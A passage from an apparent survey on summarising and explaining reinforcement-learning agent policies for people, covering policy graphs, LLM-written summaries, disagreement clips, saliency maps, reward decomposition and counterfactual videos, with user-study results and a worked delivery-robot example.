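| Stairs on the straight line to the drop-off, with a short way around | Goes around | Wrong | Right |

The graph has no node for mud or stairs, and the sentence leaves out how far the robot will go to avoid mud. More nodes or a longer sentence would fix this, but a summary that covers every exception is as hard to read as the policy. The designer therefore needs a way to decide which differences between states need their own nodes.

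### Splitting states into nodes

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, make this decision with the agent's own value function, which gives the total future reward it expects from each state. They call the result an abstract policy graph. Their algorithm needs the policy, the value function and a set of recorded steps, and it describes states by yes/no features:

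1. Discard any recorded step in which the current policy would act differently, since it may come from an earlier stage of training.
2. Sort the remaining steps into one group per action.
3. In each group, measure how strongly each feature affects the value.
4. Split the group that contains the highest-scoring feature into "yes" and "no". Measure again and repeat until no score exceeds a threshold.
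5. Count where the steps in each final group lead. These shares become the probabilities on the graph's arrows.

The score for a feature $f$ is the size of

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the group's states that have the feature and $q_1$ is their average value. $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the same figures for the states without it.

Suppose the delivery robot moves up in 100 recorded steps. The average value is −4 in the 50 steps where it has a parcel and −14 in the 50 where it still has to collect one, so "carrying" scores $10 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. Mud is close by in 20 of the 100 steps. The average value is −11 in those steps and −8.5 in the rest, so "near mud" scores $2.5 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 1$. The algorithm splits the group by "carrying" because it has the higher score. If mud makes the same difference to the value with and without a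 parcel, "near mud" still scores 1 in each half.

Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap between the best and the second-best action. For the delivery robot that gap is 1. The score for mud doesn't exceed 1, so mud doesn't appear in the graph.

Sorting by action can also produce nodes that a user can't tell apart. "Moves up, carrying" and "moves right, carrying" are separate nodes, but someone who knows only that the robot has a parcel can't tell which node the robot is in. The designer should check that each node's features lead to a single action, and add features if they don't.

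Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on an artificial manufacturing task, where the agent makes one item at a time and may need other items to do so. In a small example, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, but making item 3 uses up item 4, so the agent makes 4, 3, 4 and then 1. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. A graph built from 10% of the unfinished states correctly showed whether a feature mattered in a given state in more than 93% of cases, and one built from 80% did so in 98.7%. As the task grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

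Predictions several steps ahead were reliable only when the outcomes of actions were certain. When an item sometimes survived being used, accuracy fell steadily with the number of steps predicted, probably because the probabilities on the arrows are averages over all the states in a node. The three-node graph of the delivery robot has this problem even though the robot's moves always succeed. If the pick-up point is always ten moves from the start, one step in ten from "no parcel" leads to "carrying". The graph therefore gives the robot a 65% chance of having the parcel after ten steps ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), although it always has the parcel by then.

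### Adding words to the graph

Topin and Veloso did not test their graphs on people, and a graph with numbered nodes is hard to read. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS, which labels each node with a sentence. Its inputs are fewer than 500 recorded steps and a list of phrases from the user, such as "moving right slowly".

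CAPS groups the steps with a clustering method based on a decision tree. The method scatters artificial points evenly among the real data and trains the tree to tell them apart. Regions that contain mostly real points become clusters, and cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives more or fewer of them. To choose the level $l$, CAPS minimises

$$\text{value error}(l) + \text{average entropy}(l) + \lambda\, n_l$$

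The value error measures how badly the graph's arrows predict the value of each node. The entropy is high when the agent takes many different actions within a node. The number of nodes is $n_l$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large graph. The arrows show the agent's actions and their probabilities, and a red outline marks the 10% of nodes where its choice is least random.

CAPS labels a node with every phrase that is true in more than a fixed share of the node's states. It joins mutually exclusive phrases with "or", and joins others with "and" if they tend to occur together. The earlier method by Hayes and Shah included a phrase only if it was true in all the states, so a single exception could remove it. For one node in a pole-balancing task, their method produced no label. CAPS avoids empty labels but allows inaccurate ones, since with a threshold of 50% a phrase could be false in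 almost half of a node's states.

Liu and colleagues measured the graphs' fidelity, which is the share of about 2,000 simulated steps in which the agent took the action given by the graph. CAPS matched or beat the earlier graphs of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues in four of five tasks. But fidelity gives little weight to rare states. If the delivery robot is at a short detour in 10 steps out of 1,000 and faces the stairs in 2, the three-node graph could be wrong in all 12 of these important steps and still have a fidelity of 98.8%.

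The user study had 163 participants from Mechanical Turk and used Mountain Car, a simulation in which an agent must drive a weak car up a hill. The car can't climb the hill directly, so the agent first backs up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Participants saw one frame, picked the matching node, learned which node was correct and then predicted the next action.

| Graph shown | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
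|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

(The abstract gives 80% and 10% for CAPS and the next best graph, which doesn't match the 70% and 16% in the results.)

People without a graph did far worse than if they had guessed at random among the car's three possible actions. Most of them must have shared the same wrong idea of how the car climbs the hill. CAPS clearly corrected it, but the comparison with the other graphs is less informative because their nodes had no text. It shows that people can find their place on a labelled graph, but not that CAPS groups states better. Participants also had the graph in front of them, so the study tested whether they could read it rather than whether they had learned the policy.

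In a second study, students could ask what would happen if the agent acted differently, and CAPS gave the expected number of steps and the probability of failure. Afterwards, 21 of 44 students were more confident that they understood the Mountain Car agent, and 8 were less so. The study had no comparison group, so the questions may not have caused the change.

### Describing intermediate goals

A graph can also leave out most states and show only landmarks, as in the method by Sreedharan and colleagues. A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every successful run of the policy, such as "the robot has the parcel". Users can ask for more detail about the steps between two landmarks. Sreedharan and colleagues also ran a user study, in which participants tended to choose landmarks when they summarised a policy themselves.

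*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, by Luss and colleagues, uses "strategic states" instead. The method first groups states that the policy can easily move between, even if it takes different actions in them. It then selects states from each group that lie on many of the policy's likely routes to other groups. If a wall with two gates divided the delivery robot's yard, each side would probably form a group and the gates would be strategic states. Neither gate would be a landmark if the robot sometimes used one and sometimes the other.

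Intermediate goals are easy to follow because people often describe their own plans this way. They also work for long tasks, where a list of single actions would be useless. But they reveal little about how the agent gets from one goal to the next. For example, a robot that drives through every puddle on its way to a parcel has the same intermediate goal, reaching the parcel, as a robot that avoids the puddles.

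### Teams of agents

With several agents, the number of joint states multiplies, and users also need to know which agents work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a team's policy as its most probable sequence of tasks. They group joint states by facts such as "victim found" and "fire put out", and estimate the probability of each transition from recorded runs. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so giving each transition a length of $-\ln(\text{probability})$ makes the most probable path the shortest one, which a standard route-finding algorithm can find.

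In their example, a drone and two ground robots carry out a rescue. The grouped policy still has 63 states and 577 transitions, but the summary has three steps: the drone and one ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire. Even the most probable sequence can be rare. This one has eight states, so it has seven transitions. If each transition had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole sequence in only 21% of runs. A designer should show the sequence's probability next to it.

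This method assumes that a single policy controls the whole team. If each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, there may be no fixed order of tasks to report. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore draw a diagram that leaves the order open where it is unknown:

1. List the tasks that each agent completed, in the order in which it completed them.
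2. Draw one node for each task and label it with every agent that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one on the same agent's list.
4. Remove any arrow that the others already imply.

Suppose one delivery robot brings a parcel and another clears a gate, and then the two lift a heavy crate together. In the graph, the parcel and the gate each have an arrow to the crate, but there is none between the parcel and the gate, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

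For a rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, these diagrams had 8 nodes and about 8 arrows on average, while separate policy graphs for the agents had 534 nodes and 525 arrows in total. The comparison favours the diagrams because each one covers a single run, whereas the policy graphs covered 100 runs, which produced 100 different diagrams. An arrow shows only that an agent did one task before another in that run, so the order may have been a coincidence.

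In a study with 20 people, each participant used both kinds of summary and answered six questions about each, such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs, a significant difference. However, the researchers had replaced the new summaries' diagrams with a table of who does what, a list of ordering rules and the frequencies of the three most common plans. Participants could therefore read some of the answers directly from the new summaries, but with the policy graphs they had to work them out by comparing the agents. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

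Boggess and colleagues also generate answers to questions, using "must" for conditions that always come first and "may" for those whose order is unknown. In a separate study, 21 people made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with answers that left out the uncertain conditions. The wording avoids overstating what is known, but it can become uninformative. In a warehouse with 4 agents and 19 tasks, the program marked all 153 conditions in its answers as uncertain.

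### Tips that improve the user's own decisions

Some people want to do the agent's job themselves, and for them a complete account of the policy may be unnecessary. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, select a single rule of the form "if this condition is true, take this action". Their method estimates how much each possible tip would have improved people's recorded attempts at the task, and selects the tip with the largest gain $G$:

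$$G(\text{tip}) = \sum_{(s,\,a)} \big[\,Q^*(s, b) - Q^*(s, a)\,\big]$$

The sum covers every recorded step where the tip applies. At each step, $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action the person took and $b$ is the action the tip recommends. $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the best possible policy. The formula assumes that following the tip hardly changes which states people reach.

Suppose people steer the delivery robot by remote control. In 100 recorded trips, they drive through mud 50 times when they could have taken a short detour, losing 1 point each time, and fall down the stairs twice, losing 16 points each time. A tip about short detours would save 50 points and one about the stairs would save 32, so the formula selects the tip about detours. If people already took every short detour, that tip would save nothing, even though it would still be true of the robot. A tip therefore describes a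 difference between people's policy and the agent's, and someone who has learned it may still be unable to predict most of what the agent does.

Bastani and colleagues tested their tips in a game where players manage a virtual kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and try to finish four burgers as quickly as possible. In the easier version, players had all three workers for three rounds. In the harder one, the chef left after two rounds and players continued for four more without her. The researchers first recorded 355 people playing without tips, then assigned 2,328 new players to one of four groups: no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip earlier players recommended most often, or a baseline tip based on frequent actions of the best policy, whether or not those actions mattered.

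| | With the chef | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible steps | 20 | 34 |
| Average with the algorithm's tip, last round | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Players who reached the fewest steps with the algorithm's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Players who did so in the other groups | 24–29% | Under 1% |

The algorithm's tip led to significantly faster play than any of the alternatives in both versions. Without the chef, its tip was "Server should cook twice". Earlier players had also recommended that the server cook, but only once, which was not enough. The baseline tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", correctly described the best policy but made people slower than no tip at all. It concerned the end of the game, when players could no longer gain much.

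Players followed the earlier players' tip more often than the algorithm's, especially when there was no chef. The algorithm's tip, to have the server cook twice, seemed unreasonable because she cooks slowly and players had just learned not to let her cook. Players followed each tip more often as they gained experience. If people reject a correct rule because it sounds wrong, the designer could add an example that shows why it works.

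### Letting a language model write the summary

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what a summary can express, such as a list of features or a form of rule. A language model can describe patterns that nobody listed, but it can also invent them. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, give the full version of SySLLM, which writes a summary from recorded runs:

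1. Run the agent and translate each observation and action into text. For example, the text might record that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and that it picks up the key.
2. Store these descriptions in order, with the reward and the number of the run.
3. Give them to a language model together with a description of the task and instructions for a short summary. If the record is too long, have the model summarise parts of it and then summarise those summaries.
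4. Generate several candidate summaries. Use a second model to represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and compute their average.
5. Rank the candidates by their distance from the average and keep the one in the middle of the ranking.

Summaries close to the average tend to be general and those far from it more specific, so the last step is a compromise between generality and specificity. It doesn't check whether a summary is true, so a mistake that appears in every candidate will also appear in the final text.

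The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo and applied the method to seven agents in simple grid worlds, with 50 runs each, and two in Crafter, a survival and crafting game, with 5 runs each. Of the three agents that had to unlock a door, one had a wide view, one could see only a 3-by-3 area and one acted at random. The summary described the agent with the 3-by-3 view as following the wall on its right and reacting only to nearby objects. The random agent's summary described its behaviour as unstructured. This is reassuring, since a language model might have invented a strategy for it.

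To test the accuracy of the generated summaries, the researchers recruited three experts per agent, all graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. The experts watched a two-minute video of the agent and wrote their own summaries from similar instructions. The researchers then divided all the summaries into single claims and compared them, scoring a match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0. Recall is the average score of the experts' claims, so it measures how much of what they noticed was also in the generated text. Precision is the average score of the generated claims. Experts also judged generated claims they had not thought of themselves, so a claim could count as correct even if no expert had written it.

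Across eight agents, average recall and average precision were both 0.84. Precision ranged from 0.77 for an agent that dodges moving obstacles to 0.93 for the random agent in Crafter. An earlier version by Admoni and colleagues, which covered only the grid-world agents, reported an average precision of 0.82. These are good scores, but at a precision of 0.84, a summary with 12 claims contains the equivalent of about two wrong claims, and the reader can't tell which ones are wrong.

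All the experts rejected the claim that an agent crossing a walled grid "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A video can show the agent turning at a wall, but not whether it "checks". Other claims have the same weakness, such as the claim that an agent avoids lava because it is aware of hazards. The experts' approval is also limited evidence that a claim is accurate, because they saw only two minutes of behaviour and could have accepted a plausible claim about something rare.

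The user study compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects video clips of important and varied moments. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant watched a two-minute video of one of the door-opening agents, then rated one summary from each method. SySLLM's text scored higher on all eight measures, including clarity, usefulness and perceived accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

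In the second task, participants saw a summary of an agent, either as text or as clips, and had to pick that agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance for all three agents, but the groups did not differ significantly from each other.

| Agent to identify | Odds ratio | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide view | 0.58 | p = 0.31 | p = 0.54 |
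| Random | 0.76 | p = 0.41 | p = 0.58 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | p = 0.39 | p = 0.0008 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean equal accuracy. The ratios fall on both sides of 1, so neither kind of summary was consistently better. They are also far enough from 1 that there could be a real difference for a particular agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

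The strong preference for text is therefore not evidence that it improved understanding. Some participants said they liked that the text explained *why* the agent acted as it did, which may partly explain the preference. But SySLLM had access only to the recorded behaviour and a description of the task, so its reasons were guesses, possibly good ones, and users should not read them as a report of how the agent makes its decisions.

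*InterPReT* (2026) shows laypeople an English account of the policy's structure. A designer can compare this text directly with the policy instead of inferring the policy from its behaviour.

### Checking the text against the policy

A designer who can run the agent doesn't have to rely on experts' impressions. She can test a generated summary in these steps:

1. Divide the text into single claims, and write down what the agent would have to do to contradict each one. Delete any claim that no behaviour could contradict.
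2. Count how often each claim is true in recorded runs that the language model has not seen.
3. Use a simulator to create situations that rarely occur in the recordings, especially dangerous ones.
4. Replace words such as "usually" with the measured frequency, and add the conditions under which the exceptions occur.
5. Test each stated reason by changing the supposed cause and nothing else.
6. Ask someone who has never seen the agent to predict its actions from the text alone, and compare the answers with the policy.

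Suppose the delivery robot comes to mud 50 times in the new recordings. It goes around the mud in the 40 cases where the detour is short and drives through it in the 10 where the detour is long. The claim that it keeps out of the mud is then true in 40 of the 50 cases. The designer can change the text to "goes around a single mud cell if that takes at most two extra moves", which is true in all 50.

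A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. If the robot passes the stairs 300 times without falling, and the passes are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of falling is about 1% per pass ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The designer can check more thoroughly by looking up the policy's action in every state beside the stairs, if there are few enough of them.

Performance figures are a weak substitute for such tests. Admoni and colleagues cite one agent's 93% success rate to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent could also succeed often by going to a more distant key. A direct test would place two keys at different distances and record which one the agent approaches. To test whether the short-sighted agent reacts only to nearby objects, the designer could move a key from just inside its view to just outside and see whether its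 behaviour changes.

Only the last step in the list can find omissions. "The robot collects the parcel and takes it to the drop-off" is true of every run, so it would pass every test of accuracy, but a reader would still have to guess what the robot does at the mud. A language model could make these predictions more cheaply than a person. But it might fill gaps in the text with its own knowledge of robots, so its correct predictions would not prove that the text contains enough information for people.

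## Comparing agents and explaining single decisions

Some users have to choose between two agents. Suppose the owner of the yard can replace the delivery robot with a new one that is identical except that a mud cell adds 5 penalty points instead of 3. The robots behave differently in only one of the four familiar situations:

| Situation | Old robot (mud adds 3) | New robot (mud adds 5) |
|---|---|---|
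| Beside the stairs | Walks on | Walks on |
| Short detour | Dry route (6 points against 7) | Dry route (6 against 9) |
| Long detour | Through the mud (7 against 8) | Dry route (8 against 9) |
| Open floor | Straight on | Straight on |

Separate summaries of the two robots would probably leave out the long detour, the one example the owner needs. HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. It puts the stairs first for both robots, with a gap of 16, and both robots walk on there. For the new robot, the short detour comes next, with a gap of 3, and the robots again do the same thing. At the long detour, the gap is only 2 for either robot.

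Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, expect this problem whenever both agents are good. Such agents are likely to treat the same states as important and act the same way in them, even if they differ in many others. If the two summaries show different situations, the user can't see what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

### Finding the disagreements

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, makes one summary for both agents. It needs a simulator and the agents' Q-values, and works like this:

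1. Let one agent, the leader, act in the simulator. In every state, look up what the other agent would do.
2. If the other agent would act differently, save the state and let that agent continue on its own for a few steps. Then return to the saved state and carry on with the leader.
3. After ten runs, swap the roles and repeat, because the leader determines which states come up.
4. Score every disagreement and show the five with the highest scores, leaving out near-duplicates.

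The score compares where the two agents end up:

$$\text{score} = \left|V(s_L) - V(s_D)\right|, \qquad V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)$$

Here $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the leader and the other agent reach a fixed number of steps after they diverge. $V_L$ and $V_D$ are the two agents' estimates of how good a state is. The algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values to between 0 and 1, because agents with different rewards may use different scales. A disagreement gets a high score if one agent reaches a state that both rate as good and the other reaches one that both rate as bad.

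Amitai and Amir look at what happens after two agents disagree, because the disagreement may not affect the outcome. Two driving agents might pass the same vehicle on different sides, each assigning a low value to the other's choice, and then end up in the same place.

For the delivery robots, the score depends heavily on how many moves ahead the algorithm looks. Suppose both robots' Q-values run from −21 to −1. Three moves after they part at the long detour, the old robot has crossed the mud and is one move from the drop-off, while the new robot is five moves away. After rescaling, both robots' values are 1 for the old robot's state and 0.8 for the new robot's, so the score is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. If the algorithm looked eight moves ahead, both robots would have delivered their parcels and the score would be 0, even though only one had crossed the mud, because the score doesn't include rewards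 and penalties along the way. A designer who cares about them could add them to the values of the final states, or at least try several lookahead lengths.

To avoid near-duplicates, the algorithm doesn't allow two clips to begin or end in the same state or to share more than a few states. It also drops a disagreement if the agents are in the same state just before the clip ends.

### Do joint summaries help people choose?

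In Amitai and Amir's first study, 74 people on Mechanical Turk compared three agents that played Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. An agent with a poorer view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, while the other saw moments when two agents disagreed, with both agents on the same screen.

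The second group picked the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs. The difference was clearest in the two pairs that included the best agent (p < 0.001 for both, against p = 0.018 for the other pair). People who saw separate summaries seemed to find the best agent indecisive, and Amitai and Amir suspect that a single clip of its frog leaping between logs gave them this impression. But the groups also saw different displays, so the study can't separate the benefit of selecting disagreements from the benefit of showing both agents on one screen.

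In the second study, 45 people had the harder task of comparing cars on a simulated motorway and saying which trait, such as speed or keeping a distance, was more dominant in each. For one pair of cars, they did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, they did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, although not significantly. One car normally kept its distance, but the DISAGREEMENTS clips showed it speeding along an empty lane, which made it look less considerate than it was. Disagreements therefore seem better at showing which agent is more skilful than at showing what each one is trying to do.

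DISAGREEMENTS also relies on a short list of possible actions. If a robot can choose any speed and direction, two robots will almost never do exactly the same thing, and nearly every state will count as a disagreement. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) instead searches for situations in which the robots diverge most. The robots have to reach a goal through a simulated crowd. A search program controls the crowd, puts both robots in the same situation and scores points when their actions differ. It also scores points when they end up far apart, because robots that keep making opposite moves could stay close together and look much the same to a viewer.

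They tested the clips on 40 people, using three versions of one robot from different stages of training:

| Clips | Better robot of two (guessing: 50%) | All three in the right order (guessing: 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowds | 54% | 30% |
| Crowds found by the search | 95% | 65% |

This is a large improvement, and people who watched random crowds did little better than guessing between two robots. But the search selects for contrast between the robots, regardless of which one performs better. For each pair of robots and each starting position, Du and colleagues showed only the highest-scoring clip. If the worse robot happened to do well in that clip, the clip would mislead people just as convincingly.

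A joint summary can also hide faults that the agents share. If both delivery robots had learned that the stairs were a shortcut, both would fall down them, and DISAGREEMENTS would never show it because the robots had made the same choice. The owner should therefore see each robot's most dangerous states as well. She also needs to know how often the robots disagree, since a difference that comes up once a year may not justify buying a new robot.

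### Highlighting what the agent looked at

A clip of the long detour shows the owner that the robots differ, but not why. The designer can accompany each example with an explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that influenced the agent's choice.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, added these maps to summaries of Pacman agents. Their method starts from the network's Q-value for an action and traces it back to the pixels on the screen, layer by layer. In the standard version, each neuron divides its share of the Q-value among the neurons that feed into it:

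$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}\,R_k$$

$R_k$ is the share of neuron $k$, and $z_{jk}$ is the amount that neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$, with negative contributions set to zero. If a neuron has a share of 12 and received contributions of 3, 2 and 1, the three contributing neurons get 6, 4 and 2. Huber and colleagues instead give all 12 to the largest contributor, so that the map shows only the most relevant objects.

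One agent was trained on the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each of the 134 participants saw five clips per agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without green maps overlaid on the video. They picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy in words, and chose which of two agents should play for them.

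| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Important clips | Important clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choice of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting important states improved the object scores significantly, with or without maps. It also improved the choice of agent, although the difference was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). The maps made no significant difference to either task. Their effect was closest to significance when they were added to random clips in the choice of agent (p = 0.062).

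The maps may have helped a little with the written descriptions. Among people who saw important clips, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088). The difference came mainly from noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. People who saw no maps knew that Pacman mattered, but didn't recognize that the agents got most of their information from the area around it.

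Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than one in three of the reasons they gave for their answers. Some found the highlights hard to follow in a moving video, and others didn't know how to interpret them. In pilot studies, agents that hadn't yet learned what was important produced scattered highlights, which some people took as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information. The maps also changed little between actions, so they were poorly suited to explaining why the agent chose one action over the others. At the long detour, a map could highlight the same mud cell for both delivery robots, although one enters it and the other walks around it.

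In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit. They trained Pacman agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. For each of four kinds of explanation, 100 people saw four situations and had to identify the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct (guessing: 25%) |
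|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those the network relied on. People did best with the video, which is a good reason to show users more behaviour before adding highlights to it.

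The expected rewards helped people mainly to recognise the agent that tried to lose a life (50.5% correct), because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other goals, people did little better than guessing. They could see how much reward the agent expected and when, but had to work out where it would come from.

### Splitting the Q-value by source

Reward decomposition gives the source directly. It divides each Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward or penalty:

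$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the part that comes from rewards of kind $c$. At the long detour, the parts are:

| Robot and route | Moves | Mud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, through the mud (chosen) | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Old robot, dry route | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| New robot, through the mud | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| New robot, dry route (chosen) | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The owner can now see that the robots treat moves alike and differ only in the mud penalty. Without these numbers, she could infer from the old robot's choice only that a mud cell adds less than 4 points.

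The parts are easy to misread, though. For the old robot, one mud cell is as bad as three moves, but the muddy route has four moves and only one mud cell. The moves therefore add up to −4 and the mud to −3, and a user might wrongly conclude that a move is worse for the robot than a mud cell. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a similar effect in Pacman. An ordinary pill earns the smallest reward in the game, but the maze has so many that an agent trained without special weights focuses on them.

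Their agents learn a separate Q-function for each kind of reward and choose the action with the highest sum, so the bars show the numbers the agents use. For an existing agent without separate Q-functions, a designer could run the policy in a simulator and total each kind of reward. These totals would show the rewards that follow each action, which may differ from the agent's estimates.

Septon and colleagues ran one study using simulated motorway driving with 127 people and another using Pacman with 159. Participants saw either important states or states the agent often encountered, with or without reward bars. They then compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and said which of the two the agent prioritised.

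Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies (p < 0.02 on the motorway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). Important states without bars helped only in Pacman. When people had the bars, which states they saw made no significant overall difference.

Important states may still have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For this car, people who saw important states with bars answered correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 44% for frequent states with bars, 26% for important states alone and 18% for frequent states alone. This is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap considerably (41–69% and 34–54%).

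As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited the bars well because it asked about priorities, which the bars displayed. The groups also differed in format, since those with bars saw still pictures while the others watched videos. The result is good evidence that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars, but it doesn't show that they could use the bars to predict what the car would do next.

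### Showing what would have followed

A counterfactual outcome shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which adapts DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. The viewer sees this continuation and the real one at the same time. When the agent drives a car, a red rectangle moves away from the real car to show where it would have gone. For a summary, COViz selects the states where the two continuations end with the largest difference in value.

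Both studies used three motorway cars with different priorities and four situations per car. In one study, each of 115 people saw one of three kinds of explanation. In the other, 49 people saw all three kinds, each with a different car. Everyone judged which of two rewards had higher priority for the car.

| Added to the summary | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | – |
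| Counterfactual outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the two additions together than with either alone. Amitai and colleagues explain that the bars show the reason for a choice and the video shows its consequences.

The groups also differed in which reward bars they saw, and this may matter as much. People given only reward bars saw them just for the action the car chose, while people given both additions also saw bars for the alternative. At the long detour, the bars for the old robot's chosen route show −4 and −3, but people need the −8 for the dry route to see why the robot rejected it. Some of the benefit of the combination may therefore have come from the extra bars. Another group with both sets of bars and no video would have settled this.

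People didn't like the combination that helped them most. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked it last and 57% ranked the counterfactual videos first. One participant called the combination too confusing. In the first study, the group with no additions was the most satisfied, at 5.4 out of 7, although the differences were not significant.

COViz works poorly when an agent can easily undo a forced action. Amitai and colleagues first tried selecting states by the gap between Q-values, but the cars returned to their original path so quickly that the two continuations looked almost the same. On open floor, the delivery robot would also take one wrong step and turn back. At the long detour, the method works for the old robot. After one forced step along the dry route, it has seven moves left, while going back through the mud would add 8 penalty points, so it continues and the viewer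 sees the whole detour. If the dry route were two moves longer, the robot would turn around. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one.

The choice of alternative action also affects what a viewer learns. When the robot is beside the stairs, its second-best action only wastes a move, so seeing it would teach the viewer nothing about the danger. The designer should force the robot to go onto the stairs instead, or let the viewer pick the action she is wondering about.

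### Which additions are worth the time

These studies didn't test whether people would have learned more from extra examples in the time they spent on the additions, so this advice is partly a judgement:

| What the user has to do | What to add |
|---|---|
| Choose between two agents | Clips of their disagreements, with a note of how often each kind occurs |
| Learn what an agent prioritises | Reward bars for the chosen action and one alternative |
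| Judge a choice whose consequences are hard to imagine | A video of what would have followed the alternative |
| Find out what information an agent relies on | Saliency maps on still pictures, with instructions for reading them |
| Predict the agent's next action | Another example, unless a test shows that an explanation helps more |

Reward bars have the best evidence, but they can take a long time to read. Septon and colleagues' motorway study showed three bars for each of five actions in eight situations, or 120 bars per car. Amitai and colleagues' combination needed 24 per car, because it covered two actions in each of four situations. The owner choosing between the delivery robots needs only the four rows of numbers at the long detour.

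Saliency maps are harder to justify for most users. Huber and colleagues noticed in their pilots that people familiar with this kind of agent found the maps easier to interpret, so they may be more useful to a developer who suspects that an agent is relying on the wrong part of the screen.

The last row of the table is the least certain, because the studies in this section covered skill, goals or priorities, and none measured how well people predicted an agent's next action. Anderson and colleagues did measure this in their strategy game, and people who had both saliency maps and reward bars sometimes predicted worse than everyone else. A designer who wants to help people predict an agent should therefore test any addition before removing examples to make room for it.

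## Testing whether people understood

Researchers publish most methods for explaining agents without testing them on people. Towers and colleagues note that only 16 of the 74 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey on explaining reinforcement learning agents included a user study. Wells and Bednarz had already listed the lack of user studies as a limitation in their 2021 review of 25 studies. For explainable AI in general, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counts 128 papers that tested their explanations on people, or 0.7% of the literature. That percentage is a little unfair, because most of the papers made no claim about people. Only 253 did, and perhaps half of those tested the claim.

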